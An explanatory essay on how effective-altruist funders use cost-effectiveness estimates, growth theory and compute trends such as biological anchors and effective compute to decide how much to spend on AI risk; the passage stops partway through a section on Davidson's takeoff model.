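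## The case for numbers in choosing grants

Some donors rely on numbers because they get more good proposals than they can fund, and the proposals have little in common. Coefficient Giving argues in *Cost-Effectiveness* that even a rough estimate of impact helps a donor see the trade-offs and learn from the results. Colleagues can also check a written estimate more easily than a hunch. Effective altruists learned much of this approach from development economics, the study of how poor countries become richer, and some of the people who applied it to malaria later applied it to AI.

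### From bed nets to AI

Since the early 2000s, many development economists have tested aid programs with randomized controlled trials. Researchers might take 200 villages, draw lots to choose 100 that get free bed nets right away, and count malaria cases in all 200 for two years. Because chance alone decides which villages get the nets first, a large difference between the groups is almost certainly due to the nets. GiveWell relied heavily on such evidence. Lechterman (2020) notes in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* that trials were still a large part of the case for each of GiveWell's top charities in 2018.

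A trial can show that bed nets prevent deaths or that another program raises incomes, but a donor who can fund only one needs a common unit to compare them. For health, the usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life. Ten years with a condition weighted at 20%, followed by death 15 years early, add up to 17 DALYs, two from the illness and 15 from the early death. To compare health with income, GiveWell also decides how much a rise in income matters relative to preventing a death, and it compares every program with giving cash to people in poverty. GiveWell acknowledges that these weights are philosophical choices and that other inputs are difficult judgment calls, such as whether a program will work as well in practice as it did in the study.

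GiveWell then set up GiveWell Labs to look for good giving opportunities more widely. It suspected that donors had the most to gain from choosing better causes, because they asked the fewest critical questions about that choice. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014. Its staff judged causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention others give it) and tractability (whether a funder could help make real progress). Open Philanthropy counted income gains, better health and lower odds of a global catastrophe as forms of importance. Staff could therefore compare malaria and AI using the same criteria, which did not require evidence from a trial.

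GiveWell first examined AI risk in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a brief overview. In 2016 Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He rated it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

### How the calculations work

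For health grants, Coefficient Giving still works much as a development economist would. Its staff write back-of-envelope calculations, which are rough models of how much good a grant will do per dollar. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

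One unit of benefit is the value of an extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The same dollar is worth about 100 units to someone who earns $500. A year of healthy life counts as roughly 100,000 units, about the same as doubling one person's income for three years. Grants normally have to return a little over 2,000 units per dollar, or about one year of healthy life for every $50.

The "years of benefits" include only the time that a grant saves. If a grant pays for a new vaccine, staff assume that someone would eventually have developed it without the grant. By default, they assume that the grant saves five years.

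Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) includes a real case, a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that once the final trials ended in eight years, 5.5 million patients a year could benefit and 60% of them would take the drug. If it cut their death rate from 6% to 5.4%, it would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year. At 27 healthy years per death prevented, that is worth about 54 billion units. Staff thought the grant would bring the drug forward by one year, put the chance of success at 40%, and expected all the research and rollout to cost $7 million. These figures give a return of about 3,000 units per dollar.

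More than a year later, the staff thought they had been wrong on several points. They lowered the chance of success to 30%, raised the time saved from one year to three, and guessed that widespread use would take 18 years instead of eight. The delay matters because they expected tuberculosis cases to fall by 2% a year, which would leave about 18% fewer patients to treat after another decade. With only those changes, the formula gives a return of about 5,700, nearly double the original. The whole increase comes from a new opinion about how long the drug would have taken without the grant, which no trial could have measured. The staff could at least find the mistake because they had written the assumption down.

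Numbers also let grantmakers check their predictions against outcomes. Hickman reports that an internal review of about 1,000 staff predictions found them only slightly optimistic. Events that staff had given a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time.

The guide does not cover AI. Coefficient Giving says that similar principles guide all its work, but its staff have ranked grants to reduce catastrophic risks in five tiers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms*. Most AI grants probably aren't based on a calculation like the one for tuberculosis. Numbers matter more at an earlier stage, when a donor decides how much to spend on AI and which kinds of AI work to favor.

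### Why donors want a date

To compare work on AI with bed nets, a donor needs to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, when the AI that might cause it will arrive, and how much a grant would reduce the risk. *Navigating risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a research report for donors, begins its key points by saying that highly capable general AI is likely within a couple of decades and possible within a few years.

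An example with invented numbers shows why the date matters so much. Suppose a donor has $10 million and three options. Bed nets save one life for every $5,000, so the whole sum would save 2,000 lives. A team that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities can start now, but its methods will be out of date in ten years. Doctoral fellowships for safety researchers will achieve nothing for ten years and a good deal after that.

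The donor believes that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people. That is 50 million expected deaths. The testing team would remove one ten-thousandth of this risk, equal to 5,000 lives, but only if transformative AI arrives within ten years. The fellowships would remove three ten-thousandths, equal to 15,000 lives, but only if it arrives later. Multiplying by the chance of each arrival time gives the expected number of lives saved:

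| Grant of $10 million | AI probably late (20% within ten years, 60% after) | AI probably soon (80% within ten years, 10% after) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Doctoral fellowships | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Bed nets | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The fellowships are the best choice if AI is probably late and the worst if it is probably soon. The testing team beats them whenever an early arrival is more than three times as likely as a late one. A donor who reasons this way has an obvious use for growth models, compute data and forecasts, since all of them bear on the date. (Whether forecasts in fact changed any grants is a separate matter.)

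The example's estimates of effectiveness, however, are less reliable than its date. If the testing team and the fellowships were each a tenth as effective, bed nets would be the better grant on either date. Nobody can measure one ten-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe, and a better forecast of when AI will arrive would not help. To make a sensible guess, the donor would have to know whether a company whose model failed a safety test would hold the product back while its competitors released theirs. A sociologist who studies organizations is more likely to know that than a growth theorist. A donor who accepts the arithmetic therefore has a reason to fund both kinds of research.

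### Hits-based giving

Trials suit a donor who wants to be fairly sure that a program works. In hits-based giving, the donor accepts that most grants may fail and hopes that a few very large successes will make up for them. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is then as good as one certain to prevent 500. Coefficient Giving values a near-certain return of 3,000 and a 10% chance of 30,000 equally. Karnofsky, who set out the approach for Open Philanthropy, was willing to support projects more than 90% likely to fail.

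He argued from historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded crop research that led to the Green Revolution, a large rise in harvests in poor countries, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither had strong evidence in advance that the work would succeed. Strong evidence is expensive, so a donor who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and funded.

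Donors concerned with AI risk still use many of the methods of development economics. They multiply the size of a benefit by its probability, ask what would happen without their money, and compare each grant with the next best use of the same dollars. But they cannot rely on experiments or measured outcomes. Researchers cannot randomly assign transformative AI to countries, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell whether a grant prevented one. A grantmaker who funds drug trials can start from the fact that about half of Phase 1 trials advance to Phase 2, but there is no such record for a technology that has never existed. AI donors instead use growth models, compute trends and forecasters' probabilities.

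Some development economists might envy AI donors, who went back to older, larger questions by paying for theories of growth. In *More evidence won't save development*, Moss complains that trials pulled his field away from big questions, such as how societies become productive, and toward whatever is easy to test. He points to a 2003 study of deworming pills in western Kenya that researchers are still arguing about more than 23 years later.

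Hits-based donors also gave up the safeguard of trials, which can show that a program doesn't work even when all of a donor's friends believe in it. Karnofsky thought a hits-based donor should accept some risk of conflicts of interest and intellectual "echo chambers", because the best ideas might well come from people who shared the donor's values. He did want grantmakers to disclose their connections and look for the strongest counterarguments. But a donor who expects nine failures in ten learns little from any one of them, and may take many years to discover that everyone in their circle was wrong. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on an effective altruist forum, proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

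### The objection from politics

In July 2015 *Boston Review* published a debate about effective altruism, led by Peter Singer, a philosopher whose ideas helped inspire the movement. In his reply, Daron Acemoglu worried that when charities take over services such as health care, people lose trust in the state and have less reason to hold it to account. He also argued that long-run growth may depend on political institutions. If so, a watchdog such as Amnesty International could be doing enormous good that nobody can measure.

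Two weeks later, in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, Clough (2015) made the related criticism that trials often miss a charity's unintended effects on institutions, especially where the charity works alongside a state welfare program. A charity's clinic might do well in its trial while a nearby public clinic gets worse because the families most able to complain have left it.

Lechterman explains why relying on randomized trials pushes donors toward small programs. A research team can hand out bed nets to randomly chosen villages, but it cannot randomly assign citizens to countries with different public health systems. Donors who insist on evidence from trials will therefore tend to choose nets, even though reforming institutions may do far more good. As an example of such reform, Lechterman cites China's agricultural reforms, which get much of the credit for lifting 800 million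 people out of poverty.

The choice of unit can also mislead. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, imagines a donor who can pay contractors to build a village water system or help the villagers build their own. When finished, the contractors' system works better and looks like the better buy. But villagers may take better care of a system they built themselves, and they will have learned skills they can use again. DALYs also leave out the value people place on running their own affairs.

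Defenders of effective altruism have several answers. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Is There a Conflict Between Altruism and Economic Growth* (2015) objects that Acemoglu gave no evidence that charitable giving harms growth. That is a fair criticism of his short reply, but Gabriel cites some evidence that services from outside the state can weaken the state in certain circumstances. *Effective altruism*, a published response to Gabriel, denies that the movement is just trials and DALYs applied to poverty, but concedes that some of his criticisms need significant further study.

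Singer answered that effective altruists would work for large reforms whenever the expected value was higher. Kuhn named his essay *The Slippery Utilitarian* after this move. The move protects the principle of doing the most good, but the critics were mainly complaining about practice. Donors will switch to political work only if their methods can show that its expected value is higher.

Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, gives a more careful defense. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while volunteers build a fence around it. One more volunteer would make no difference to the fence but could save several children as a lifeguard, so that person should be a lifeguard. Freiman applies this to individuals whose vote or donation will not change an institution. The argument is persuasive for them, but much less so for a donor as large as Coefficient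 Giving, which can fund the work of changing institutions. Freiman accepts that effective altruism already requires supporting institutional change when that would do the most good.

The donors' own calculations show that estimates of a grant's return can include politics. In another of Open Philanthropy's examples, the grant pays to test a handheld scanner that finds lead in paint, and the return depends nearly entirely on governments. Staff guessed that countries with 20% of the lead problem would adopt the method, and they gave the scanner's development 10% of the credit for the results, leaving the rest to regulators and campaigners. They calculated a return of about 6,500 and found that it stayed above the bar of 2,000 if any single guess was too optimistic. But their ranges went down to 10% for adoption and 5% for credit. If both low figures are right, the return falls to about 1,600,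 which is below the bar. Someone who studies how regulators behave could have narrowed both ranges.

Coefficient Giving itself warns that models can overvalue what is easy to measure and undervalue basic research and policy change. Lechterman doubts that simply moving money into politics would solve the problem. He argues that the same preference for measurement would favor shallow policy changes over deep ones, and that more political spending by wealthy donors could drown out poorer people.

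The complaint about trials mostly does not apply to AI donors, since their grants do not depend on trials and many go to governance groups, but a broader version does. *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a summary by a socialist critic, argues that effective altruists underrate social analysis because it is speculative. A hits-based donor cannot easily dismiss social analysis for that reason. One of Karnofsky's own examples of a philanthropic hit, taken from a book by the political scientist Steven Teles, was the American conservative legal movement. Its donors spent heavily for years on changing the legal profession without being able to predict whether it would work.

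## The case for growth theory

Growth theorists insist on a formal model because intuition is a poor guide to whether AI would cause explosive growth. People can easily believe either that growth must explode once AI can do research or that it can't because new ideas keep getting harder to find. In the standard model, automating research alone may well not cause explosive growth, but automating both research and the production of goods does, even if ideas get much harder to find.

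### The two equations

The first equation, for the production of goods, is the one that economists use to calculate total factor productivity:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K capital, L labor and α the weight of capital. Growth theorists treat A, total factor productivity, as the stock of useful ideas. The other equation describes research:

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × R^λ

Here dA/dt is the yearly increase in A, R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the general pace of discovery. The exponent λ describes how the pace of discovery changes with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas; if it is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and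 negative if new ideas are harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

Suppose that all researchers are human and that their number grows at a rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λ × n, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Growth is steady only when the two keep pace, which happens when

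growth rate of A = r × n, where r = λ ÷ (1−φ)

With an r of 0.32 and 4% more researchers every year, ideas grow by about 1.3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress slowly fades. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so Davidson (2021) also treats long stagnation as a serious possibility in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

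The value of r has to come from data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares US productivity growth with the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by the pay of college-educated workers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Growth per effective researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. If λ is 1, an r of 0.32 fits this decline provided that A rose by about 1.6% a year, a plausible average for the period.

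Bloom and colleagues use A for total factor productivity, which raises the output of capital and labor alike, so their r fits the equations above. In many other growth models, A raises only the productivity of labor. Using the estimate in those models requires dividing it by 1 − α, which turns 0.32 into about 0.49 when α is 0.35.

### Replacing people with machines

If machines could do every job, in factories and laboratories, capital would replace labor in the first equation, which would become Y = A × K, and machines would replace the researchers in the second. A shortage of people to operate machines would no longer limit what additional machines could produce.

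For example, if every dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest a quarter of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, then the stock of machines and output both grow by 7.5% a year. Some of the new machines do research, so A keeps rising. Once A doubles, the economy grows by 20% a year, and once A doubles again, it grows by 45%. Growth speeds up this way for any r above zero, but it takes longer when r is low.

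If machines take over research but people still make the goods, extra machines run into diminishing returns. In the long run capital grows in line with output, and the first equation then makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at 0.35, 1% more ideas eventually leads to about 1.5% more capital, and so to about 1.5% more machine researchers. The extra researchers speed up discovery, but the same 1% also makes the next idea harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the first effect is larger:

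λ ÷ (1−α) > 1 − φ, which is the same as α + r > 1

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) derives this condition in a slightly more general form. With an r of 0.32, the sum is 0.67 and growth does not accelerate. With an r of 0.8, the sum is 1.15 and growth accelerates. If λ is 1 and the population is constant, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate of ideas by about two-thirds in the first case and raises it by about 22% in the second. The table shows the long-run result for each kind of automation.

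| Work done by machines | r = 0.32 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ideas grow at 0.32 × n | Ideas grow at 0.8 × n |
| Research only | Ideas grow at 0.63 × n | Growth keeps accelerating |
| Goods only | Growth jumps, then rises slowly | Growth jumps, then rises faster |
| Both | Growth keeps accelerating | Growth keeps accelerating |

The third row shows that machines that can build more machines speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still do all the research. This might surprise a donor who expects AI scientists to set off the explosion. A donor may therefore learn more from the progress of robots in construction and manufacturing than from another success in the laboratory.

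Automating research alone could still matter a great deal, because r is uncertain. If α is 0.35, r must exceed 0.65. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who think that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew. Correcting for this raises the estimate of r to about 0.6, just short of the threshold. AI would avoid this decline in ability, since a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. For computer chips alone, r may be around 5, and for software it seems to be above 1. These estimates don't account for how much the two industries benefited from discoveries made elsewhere, so the true returns are probably lower.

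Other theories are less favorable. Some research may have to happen in sequence, with each experiment depending on the last, in which case a million extra researchers would add little. AI may also need data that only a larger economy can generate. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit for some years before a better one appears. If AI cuts those years to months, the company may not invest.

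Even a low r allows a temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers worldwide, and the stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. The boom might last long enough to automate the production of goods as well, which would make it permanent.

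Natural resources limit growth less than one might expect, because they account for under 5% of income. If their share were exactly 5% and machines did all the work, each 1% of growth in ideas would produce 20% growth in output, compared with about 1.5% today. Output would then grow at a steady 20% rather than accelerate, but a donor may reasonably consider that difference unimportant.

### Ten thousand years of growth

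A similar feedback loop may already have happened once, with people instead of machines. For most of history, larger harvests fed more children, some of whom grew up to have ideas that made later harvests larger. Growth theorists who study very long periods use this loop to explain why world economic growth has sped up so much.

Roodman (2020) tested the idea for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He assembled estimates of gross world product, the world's total output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They start at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and end at about $74 trillion. He fitted a model in which the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy and random shocks represent events such as the Black Death.

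The model fits most of the history well, but it also predicts that output will become infinite, which is impossible. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman knew of precedents. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly set the date of infinity at Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968.

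Roodman took infinity as a sign that the model fails beyond a certain point, but not as a reason to ignore the model. He showed that ordinary economics produces the instability once people can invest in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice as many factories each produce twice as much. The next round of investment is four times as large, so it triples every input and multiplies output by nine, to 36. The older models that economists teach keep growth steady by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much anyone spends on it.

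Roodman also reported that his model underestimated growth in the 19th century, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it would predict. In a version with natural resources that the economy can use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the range of possible futures is wide, and that funders should try to make the bad ones less likely.

Davidson explained the slowdown that Roodman's model missed. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and the loop broke. Since then, output per person at the technological frontier has grown by close to 2% a year. Machines that can replace workers would restore the loop, because people can build more of them whenever output rises, so on this view explosive growth would be a return to the pattern that held before 1880.

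The evidence for the old pattern is suggestive but thin. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from each other since the last ice age: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in exactly the same order as their original populations, as the theory predicts. But these are only five cases, and Eurasia had other advantages. Many economic historians think growth was close to zero until a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, another jump is still possible, but the first one gives no reason to expect it.

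### Work that machines cannot do

All of this assumes that machines can take over every task. In their chapter on AI and growth from the NBER's 2017 conference, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens if some tasks can't be automated. They used a task-based model in which tasks depend on one another, as a restaurant needs both a cook and someone to wash the dishes.

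The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero a shortage of one task can't be made up at all, and as the elasticity rises, the shortage matters less and less. A value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple. If x is the amount done of each task, then

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/x over all tasks)

If output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/x, where x is the amount done of each task, then an economy that does one unit of each of 100 tasks has an output of 1. If AI can then do 80 of those tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, 1/x falls to zero for them. It stays at 1 for the other 20, so the average falls to 0.2 and output rises only fivefold, to 5.

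The fivefold figure assumes that workers stay where they are. If everyone whose task became free moves into the remaining 20 tasks, each gets five times as many workers, and output rises 25-fold. Trammell and Korinek's version of the model includes this move. Retraining 80% of the workforce would take a long time, so the real figure would probably start near five and climb. Either way, the gain stops, and an economy growing by 30% a year would use it up in about six years if it is fivefold and about twelve if it is 25-fold.

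The model also helps explain why automation has not sped up growth so far. Suppose each year machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do. With an elasticity of 0.5 and enough capital, output then grows at a steady rate of about 2% a year, even as machines do more and more of the work.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life, yet a chart of American growth shows hardly any trace of them. The steady-automation case is consistent with this history. For AI to be different, it would have to automate the remaining tasks at an increasing pace, or automate all of them, and we can't tell from historical growth rates whether it will.

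Current data can give some warning of explosive growth. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, ran seven tests on American data for signs that it was approaching, such as a rising share of income going to capital. Five showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would not arrive until about 2100. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change the results. They add that if growth took off because AI had automated research, such data might give very little warning.

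### What the economists told Davidson

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, a co-author of the bottleneck chapter, wrote one of the most skeptical reviews of Davidson's report. He praised its clarity and balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* presents him as the main opposing voice.

Jones first addressed the historical argument. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again, to 30%. Jones objected that the ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03%, it has already risen a hundredfold; if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%. That is a good answer to anyone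 who dismisses 30% as absurd, but it gives no positive reason to expect such growth, and Davidson did not claim that it did.

Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 700 times richer, which he rounded up to 1,000. By comparison, Americans today live at about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation. Davidson answered that much of humanity's early progress had gone into supporting more people rather than making them richer. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would produce roughly as much progress as the past century.

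The main disagreement was over bottlenecks. Jones argued that the things people want but cannot produce much more efficiently come to dominate the economy. Self-driving cars, for instance, would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Jones also described an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Gains like that made food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. The cost of computing has fallen even faster without speeding up growth.

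Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he understood to be a standard elasticity of two-thirds, calculated that it would quadruple. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would double. Much of what had sounded like a clash of worldviews was therefore a disagreement about one parameter, which economists can try to measure. A verbal argument about bottlenecks probably would not have revealed this.

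Jones and Davidson made less progress on politics. Jones expected doctors, lawyers, airlines and public employees to resist being replaced, as workers and owners already do at ordinary rates of change. Davidson thought this could cause long delays but not prevent an explosion permanently, since one country that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest and others would copy it. His reply assumes that at least one capable country would go ahead and that the others could not stop it, but the model covers neither assumption. By the end, Jones conceded that a limited period of very fast growth, perhaps a decade, was more plausible than a permanent change.

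Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who commented on the report, has questioned whether better technology has to show up as growth. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, people might eat the same amount and return 90% of the land to nature. That would be a wonderful result, but agricultural output would not have grown. This matters to donors because AI could be transformative, or dangerous, without an explosion in measured output.

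Erdil and Besiroglu returned to the question in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), with support from Open Philanthropy. They examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, because too little is known about how strictly governments would regulate AI and how fast companies would adopt it. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called both this review and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

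### Why this branch suited donors

Open Philanthropy paid for this work to check Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. In a draft of her compute report, she had put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. If economists had good grounds for ruling out such growth this century, her estimates had to be wrong, and a case for spending heavily on AI risk would have been weaker. Davidson investigated whether economists had such grounds and concluded that they didn't.

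Donors trying to prevent a catastrophe care most about unlikely outcomes, and ordinary economic forecasts were of little use for studying these. In one survey, experts' average estimate of growth per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, but the survey did not cover outcomes they considered very unlikely. Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity covers only a decade and a limited set of tasks. Growth theorists, however, can reason about an economy that has never existed, as long as they can describe it in equations.

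Growth theory also gave donors a probability. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying the two gives a lower bound of 10%, and an appendix gives his actual estimate as about 30%. A grantmaker can use a number like this to compare AI and malaria as causes to fund.

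The first figure in the calculation, 30%, dates from 2021, and forecasters, including those on Metaculus, have since come to expect general AI much sooner. A donor who now raised that figure to 90% and kept the second at one in three would get a result of 30%, with no change in the growth theory.

Newer papers have moved closer to the decisions donors face. In 2025, Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues extended the condition for explosive growth to cover improvements in chips and software together. Researchers at Epoch AI built a growth model around computing power. Charles Jones examined the trade-off between growth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) and followed it with *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Both papers weigh lost consumption against a lower chance of catastrophe, which is close to the choice a donor makes with every grant.

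But the equations only gave the conditions for an explosion. To reach his one in three, Davidson had to judge whether those conditions would hold in practice. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, and admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. Political scientists and sociologists study several of the bottlenecks he listed, such as regulation and people's slowness to adjust to new technology.

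## The case for tracking computing power

Growth models show what would have to happen for AI to cause explosive economic growth, but not when it would happen. To estimate the timing, donors paid people to track chips, training runs and spending.

Compute has a standard unit, while the quality of data or algorithms does not. In a 2022 explainer, Epoch AI gave two more reasons to focus on compute. Many methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Studies of "scaling laws" had also found that AI systems improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more compute, so a trend in compute gives some idea of future abilities.

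According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown steadily since 2010, by 4.4-fold a year, mostly because developers spent more. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports fivefold growth a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

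### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy turned such trends into dates. The harder step was to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, because nobody had ever trained such a system. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the compute needed to match it. One way was to count what a brain does while a child grows up. Another was to count what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Three more assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differed in the "horizon length", which is how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra called these estimates biological anchors and gave each a weight:

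| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Up to 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years of experience | 10^37 | 20% |
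| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems have used | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

To project when someone could afford that much compute, Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, maximum spending on a training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Together, these trends would make the largest affordable training run about 2.5 times as powerful each year.

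Although the highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, a true requirement ten times higher than expected would delay transformative AI by only about two and a half years, at least until spending or hardware reaches its ceiling. Combining all the anchors gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like system with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

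The date is much more sensitive to the growth rates. A 100-million-fold increase takes about 20 years if effective capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, but only eight if it grows tenfold. Cotra's weakest estimate was for the growth rate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she had spent the least time on. She based it mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers had been improving those models for one narrow test. Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed.

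Cotra released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* and called her numbers "very much in flux." Holden Karnofsky still described it as the most informative forecast of transformative AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. Readers could change any assumption they disagreed with and see how the forecast date changed.

### Effective compute

Researchers often combine hardware and software in a single measure:

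effective compute = training compute × gain from better software

If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double. "Software" here includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model is currently rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in chips is rising 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures. For software, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

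Suppose that a company trains a model this year with 10^26 operations and follows these trends. Next year it will use 5 × 10^26 operations, and with software ten times as efficient, they will do as much as 5 × 10^27 would do today. Effective compute has then grown 50-fold in a year. The result depends heavily on the software figure:

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
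|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 2.4 years |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 1.7 years |

Other estimates of the software gain vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about threefold a year, though it looks at the cost of running models rather than training them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the other extreme. Both used Epoch's data. Ho attributes the spread to the small number of models whose training compute outsiders know, and to tests that become too easy within a few years. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be more than 200 million-fold.

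Hardware and software may also depend on each other. In one experiment Ho describes, a modern language model architecture was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much software progress is of this kind, it would slow once companies stopped increasing the compute they train with. AI researchers might then find it hard to cause an explosion in software alone.

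### Davidson's takeoff model

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used effective compute to estimate the length of takeoff, the time from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. He counted a task only if using AI for it would be profitable and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year. Workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion of annual output, so AI that could do 20% of these tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

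Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. For the speed, a simple calculation that assumed no help from AI had effective compute growing about threefold a year, which gave a takeoff of eight years. A more careful version that included more of the obstacles to investment gave 12 years.

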